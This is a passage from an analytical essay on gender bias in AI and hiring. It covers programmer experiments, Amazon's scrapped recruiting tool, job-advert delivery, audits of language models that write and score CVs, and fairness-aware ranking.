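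This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the argument, though the experiment could have missed a small difference. Women made up 29 percent of the 400 participants, so there were about 116 of them, or roughly 29 in each group if the groups were equal. The task also gave programmers' views of the world little chance to affect the results, because the researchers had already chosen the goal and supplied the data. Developers at a company may choose both, and Bernheim and Vincent worry most about those choices. According to its registration, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the experiment began in May 2019, two months after the book came out, so Bernheim and Vincent could not have taken it into account.

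The results also bear on their other remedy, training. The simple reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by making their predictions less erratic, but had little effect on bias. The technical guide reduced bias for programmers who understood it, but most did not follow it, and the group given the guide wrote worse programs overall than the group given only the reminder. A company that wants to train its engineers would probably have to give them practice in correcting data and check that they can do it.

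### Do mixed teams make fewer shared mistakes?

The evidence for mixed teams is better than the evidence for women as individual programmers. Cowgill and colleagues found that two men's programs were more likely to make similar errors, so averaging their predictions left much of the error in place. Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions worked better.

Suppose someone's real maths score is 250. If two men's programs both predict 260, so does their average. If a man's program predicts 260 and a woman's predicts 244, their average is 252. Neither program has to be very good for this to work, as long as they are wrong in different ways. For two equally accurate programs with no overall tendency to guess too high or too low, the formula is

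variance of the average's error = variance of one program's error × (1 + r) ÷ 2

where r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0.8, averaging removes only a tenth of the variance, while if r is 0.2, it removes four tenths. These values of r are invented, but they show why adding a colleague who makes the same mistakes does little good.

This gain in accuracy does not necessarily make a system less sexist. If both programs rate women 10 points too low, their average will also be 10 points too low. The experiment produced no evidence that women's programs lacked the bias in men's, so there is no reason to expect averaging to remove it.

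The programmers in these "teams" also worked alone, and the researchers averaged their predictions afterwards. A real team usually discusses its plans and builds one program. Its members might correct each other or adopt the most senior person's assumptions, and averaging separate predictions cannot show which would happen.

### Who notices a failure?

Most of Bernheim and Vincent's own examples concern problems that designers failed to notice. In Hommes & Libertés, they describe how an official website rejected the identity photo of Richard Lee, an engineer born in Taiwan, in 2016 because its software wrongly classified his open eyes as closed. They therefore suggest that having Lee or Buolamwini on the team might have been enough to catch such problems.

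This would plausibly have helped. Lee didn't need statistics to see the mistake, and a developer in his position could have found it by trying the program on himself. Lee and Buolamwini came across these failures as users, though, so their stories show that affected people can spot what developers have missed, but not whether they would have been heard as employees with a release date approaching. Because both of them noticed the failures, their stories also don't show how many similar failures went unseen.

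A lot depends on whether the failure is visible. Someone whose photo a website rejects knows that something has gone wrong, but a woman whose maths ability a program underrates sees only a low score and can't tell what a man with the same details would have got. A woman on the programming team who looks through 20,000 predictions would have almost as much trouble spotting the bias. To find it, the team has to split the results by sex, as Bernheim and Vincent advise, which men can also do.

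To test directly whether team makeup matters, researchers would give mixed and all-male teams the same faulty system before release and record which teams find the fault, how long they take, and whether they fix it. Cowgill and colleagues did not attempt this, since their programmers had no teammates to persuade. Some of the all-male teams would also need instructions to test the system on women. If those teams did as well as the mixed ones, a testing rule would be enough to catch such faults, and the case for hiring more women would need other reasons.

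## Do hiring systems disadvantage women, and can they be made to help them?

People can find a sexist fault in software without being able to repair it. Amazon found one in its hiring tool within about a year of starting work on it, and later gave up on the project. This is probably the most famous case of AI disadvantaging women at work, although there is no public evidence that any particular woman was denied a job because of the tool.

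### Amazon's abandoned tool

The story comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. Amazon began building the software in 2014, with a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. The software gave candidates one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon. The team made 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs, which covered ten years and came mostly from men.

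By 2015 Amazon had realised that the software was not rating female and male candidates for technical jobs alike. The software marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appear more often on male engineers' CVs.

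Amazon edited the programs to treat the offending terms as neutral, but the software could still sort candidates by sex in other ways. For example, a program that ignores "women's" can still reward verbs such as "executed". The fix for word embeddings had the same weakness.

Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, after executives lost hope in the project. Sexism was one reason, but the software also often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked.

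Bernheim and Vincent mention the case in a single line, as an example of sexist software. The full story supports their argument in one respect, because the failed repair shows how deep such a bias can go. Amazon's decision to drop the tool is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a company whose software was sexist but otherwise good at picking engineers would have had more reason to keep it.

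### Was Amazon's hiring to blame?

Isabelle Collet, who studies gender and computing at the University of Geneva, argues that Amazon's hiring policy was at fault and that the AI was a scapegoat.

Whether Collet is right depends on what the engineers trained the tool to predict, which Dastin does not specify. A shortage of women in the data would not be enough to produce the penalty. Suppose 900 men and 100 women had applied, all equally qualified, and Amazon had hired 10 percent of each. The word "women's" would not help predict who got hired, so a program trained to predict that would ignore it. If Amazon had instead hired 10 percent of the men and 5 percent of the women, the word would predict rejection, the program would penalize it, and Collet would be right.

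But the engineers may have trained the program to look for CVs that resembled the ones Amazon usually received. The word "women's" would then count against a candidate simply because it was rare, even if recruiters had treated everyone fairly, and the fault would lie in the engineers' choice of goal.

Bernheim and Vincent could accept most of Collet's objection, since they also trace biased data to existing inequalities. They would probably reject the word "scapegoat", because the people who build such software are responsible for checking what it has copied.

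### Who sees the job advert?

Software can also disadvantage women before they apply. Bernheim and Vincent's example of Google job adverts probably comes from *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), by Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta. Datta, Tschantz and Datta simulated 1,000 web users, told Google that half were men and half were women, and sent them all to the same job sites. They recorded which adverts each user saw on a news site. Adverts for a coaching service promised executive jobs paying over $200,000, and Google showed them to the "men" 1,852 times and to the "women" 318 times.

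The simulated users differed only in their declared sex, which must therefore have caused the gap. The experiment could not show how. The advertiser might have asked for men, Google's software might have learned that men clicked more often, or other advertisers might have paid more to reach women.

Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found evidence of the price effect on Facebook in *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019). They ran an advert for careers in science and technology in 191 countries. It was set to reach both sexes, but it reached over 20 percent more men than women. Women who saw it were at least as likely as men to click on it, so a lack of interest among women doesn't explain the gap. Adverts cost more to show to younger women because more advertisers compete for their attention.

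Advertisers bid for each view in an auction, and the software is designed to get as many views as possible for the money. If it costs 4 cents to show an advert to a man and 5 cents to show it to a woman, €50 spent on each sex buys 1,250 views by men and 1,000 by women, or 25 percent more views by men. The gap widens when the software favours the cheapest views, because it then spends less than half the budget on women.

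This can happen without skewed data or a stereotype, so the theory of "sexist contagion" leaves out this cause, and collecting better data would not help. An advertiser could budget more to reach women, but rules against targeting job adverts by sex, which exist partly to protect women, may make this difficult.

In October 2025, France's equality regulator, the Défenseur des droits, ruled that Facebook's system for job adverts treats users differently because of their gender and that this is indirect discrimination, according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Discrimination is indirect when an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a disadvantage without a good enough justification, so the regulator did not have to show that anyone meant to exclude women. The campaign group Global Witness brought the case with two French women's organisations,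 Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. Facebook's owner, Meta, rejected the decision, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. The Défenseur can recommend changes but cannot fine a company.

### When AI writes the CV and then marks it

Job seekers now use chatbots to write their CVs, and employers use similar software to sort them. *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 16 November 2026, is an audit study of both steps. It grew out of a project at Bocconi University in Milan. Elass (2024) registered the project in advance in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. Registration makes it harder for researchers to choose their main outcomes after seeing the results.

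The researchers had six language models write 35,280 CVs for 98 American occupations, or 60 per occupation from each model. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 among the models. The researchers varied the applicant's sex and kept the rest of the request the same. They then asked the models to score the candidates and suggest salaries.

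The CVs already differed, with those written for women more often stressing friendliness and a willingness to help colleagues and take on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. The researchers deleted names, pronouns and other direct references to sex, then trained a separate program to guess whether each CV was for a woman or a man. It was right 81 percent of the time. If a chatbot wrote the CVs, then, removing applicants' names will not hide their sex very well from an employer's software.

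The models scored women and men differently depending on the occupation. Women scored about 2.7 percent lower than men in occupations where they make up less than 10 percent of workers, and higher by about the same amount where they make up more than 80 percent. Overall, women and men scored almost the same. The models scored the same CV differently when the researchers changed the stated sex, and the wording the researchers had chosen for women and men also affected the scores.

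In simulated hiring for the occupations with the fewest women, a woman's chance of making the shortlist was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's. A small difference in scores can do this because a shortlist has a cut-off. If men's scores are spread evenly from 50 to 90 and women's from 48 to 88, women score less than 3 percent lower on average. With a cut-off of 80, however, 25 percent of the men get through and only 20 percent of the women. (These scores are invented.)

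Antipov's headline mentions women in IT, but the article gives no separate result for IT, and women hold more than 10 percent of jobs in much of that sector. The 4.8-point gap therefore doesn't necessarily apply to programmers.

The models also recommended salaries that were 1.6 percent lower for women on average when the request stated the applicant's sex, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. The gap could reach about $186 in occupations where women's actual pay is furthest below men's. When the researchers used names instead, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, while GPT 5.4 recommended more.

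*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) also found a gap between the salaries that models recommend for men and women. Researchers asked models what salary a candidate should aim for in a negotiation, and stating that the candidate was a man raised the recommended figure by $2,408 on average. In a second experiment, with 80,000 queries, only the candidates' names showed their sex. All four models tested recommended more for men, though the size of the gap varied widely. A woman who follows such advice may ask for too little without knowing that the model would have recommended more to a man.

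Telling the models to be gender-neutral made almost no difference. Telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent, according to Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). He says many companies rely on such instructions. Giving the models more detail about a candidate's education and experience made the CVs less stereotyped but did not remove the bias in scoring.

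All of these results come from simulations in English with American occupations. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes that the researchers did not follow real recruitment or measure lost wages. Employers also use other software and may have people check its choices, so the real effect on women could be larger or smaller.

### Why some audits find a preference for women

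Other audits have found that language models favour women. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked models to choose between two CVs for the same job, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. He swapped the names between the CVs so that a difference in quality could not explain the result. In the 2025 version of the paper, 22 models chose the woman about 57 percent of the time.

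Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks reached a similar result in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They added realistic details to the task, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be very selective. Models that had seemed fair in simpler tests then favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percent.

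Carrasco Farré thinks differences between occupations explain why earlier studies disagreed, since a bias against women in some jobs and against men in others can cancel out to an average near zero. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found the same split in a Mexican audit, with men favoured for typically male jobs and women for typically female ones. This does not explain Rozado's result, because the models there preferred women across a range of professions.

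The measured bias also depends on how researchers pose the question. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* points out that models favoured women when comparing two CVs, but gave men and women nearly equal ratings when scoring single CVs. If a model would give a woman 80.1 points and a man with an identical CV 80, a study of ratings will find almost no bias, but a model that has to choose may pick the woman every time. An employer who asks a chatbot to choose between two finalists could therefore get a much more biased result than one who has it score them separately.

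Forcing a model to choose between a man and a woman exaggerates any preference it has but doesn't determine which one it favours. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, asked models whether an equally qualified man or woman should get an interview for each of 332,044 real job adverts, and most of the models favoured men. They tested mid-sized models that anyone can download, so the choice of model probably accounts for some of the disagreement.

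Developers may also have overcorrected when they tried to make models less sexist. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *JobFair*, found models that scored men's CVs lower, and called this "overdebiasing". Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, studied 29 models and 177 occupations and found that alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as its developers want, increases the role of gender in hiring decisions. But overcorrection can't be the whole explanation, because the models in the November 2026 study had also had such training and still marked women down in male-dominated occupations.

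A model can favour women at one stage of hiring and men at the next. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) found in an experiment, reported in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV but recommended paying her less. An employer that checked only its shortlists would miss the bias in pay.

Karvonen and Marks found a repair that worked better than instructions. They located the direction in a model's internal numbers that corresponds to gender and neutralised it while the model read the CV. The bias usually fell below 1 percent and always below 2.5 percent. A similar method had left much bias in word embeddings, but Karvonen and Marks tested theirs on the model's decisions. The repair requires access to the model's internal workings, which employers who rent a chatbot over the internet usually lack.

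### Can software help women get hired?

LinkedIn has tried something close to Bernheim and Vincent's proposal that software recommend as many women as men. Sahin Cem Geyik, Stuart Ambler and Krishnaram Kenthapadi describe it in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019). When a recruiter searches for candidates, the software works out what share of the matching members are women and keeps their share near the top of the list close to that. In simplified form, the rule is

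women among the first k results ≥ p × k, rounded down

where p is women's share of the matching members. If women make up 30 percent of them, at least three of the first ten results must be women, and at least six of the first twenty. The same rule protects men, and the software otherwise ranks people by their scores.

In a trial, this nearly tripled the number of searches with representative results, without harming LinkedIn's business measures. The company then introduced it for all users of its recruiting service. But it aims for proportional numbers, while Bernheim and Vincent ask for equal ones. In the earlier example, with ten women and ninety men competing for ten recommendations, LinkedIn's rule guarantees one woman and theirs guarantees five. LinkedIn's rule is useful because it stops software from ranking women already in the pool too low, but it does not make up for a shortage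 of women engineers. The trial's results also do not show whether recruiters hired more women.

European law allows equal shortlists more readily than equal hiring. In *Badeck* (2000), the EU's Court of Justice accepted a German rule requiring public employers to interview at least as many qualified women as men, or all the qualified women who applied, in fields where women were under-represented. For appointments, the court had rejected automatic preference for equally qualified women in *Kalanke* (1995), but it later allowed preference if each candidate was considered individually. A list of recommendations is closer to an invitation to interview than to a job offer, so Bernheim and Vincent's idea has a reasonable chance of being lawful where women are under-represented. The EU's AI Act also classes recruitment software as high-risk, which brings extra duties such as human oversight. Carrasco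 Farré argues that audits should check each occupation separately, because an average across occupations can make an unfair system look fair.

Some of the best evidence that AI can help women comes from two field experiments on recruitment in the technology sector, reported in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024). In one, the researchers told some applicants that AI would assess them. This narrowed the gap between the shares of women and men who completed their applications, apparently because women expected less bias from AI than from people. In the other, human evaluators rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when the evaluators could see scores from an AI tool. In some cases, using AI more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants. The tool would have had to be substantially biased against women to leave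 them worse off than under human assessment.

That last result helps balance the Amazon story, because the alternative to biased software is usually a biased recruiter. But the benefit depends on the tool, and Avery and colleagues' result does not show that an employer would get the same benefit from a chatbot that marks women down in the trades with the fewest women.

AI assessment can also discourage women from applying. In an experiment by the economist Bernd Irlenbusch and colleagues, the women who disliked competition applied least often when AI alone assessed candidates, although they received the best evaluations of any group. They underestimated how well they would do. Employers who want more women to apply can't assume that announcing an AI assessor will help, and may need to tell candidates more about how they are likely to score.

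AI can also help people who assess candidates. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) gave people an assistant that suggested short phrases as they wrote about candidates' CVs. One version suggested traits stereotypically associated with women, such as "supportive" and "empathetic", while another suggested traits that go against the stereotype. As the title indicates, such an assistant can reduce bias, but the employer or its supplier has to choose which phrases it offers.
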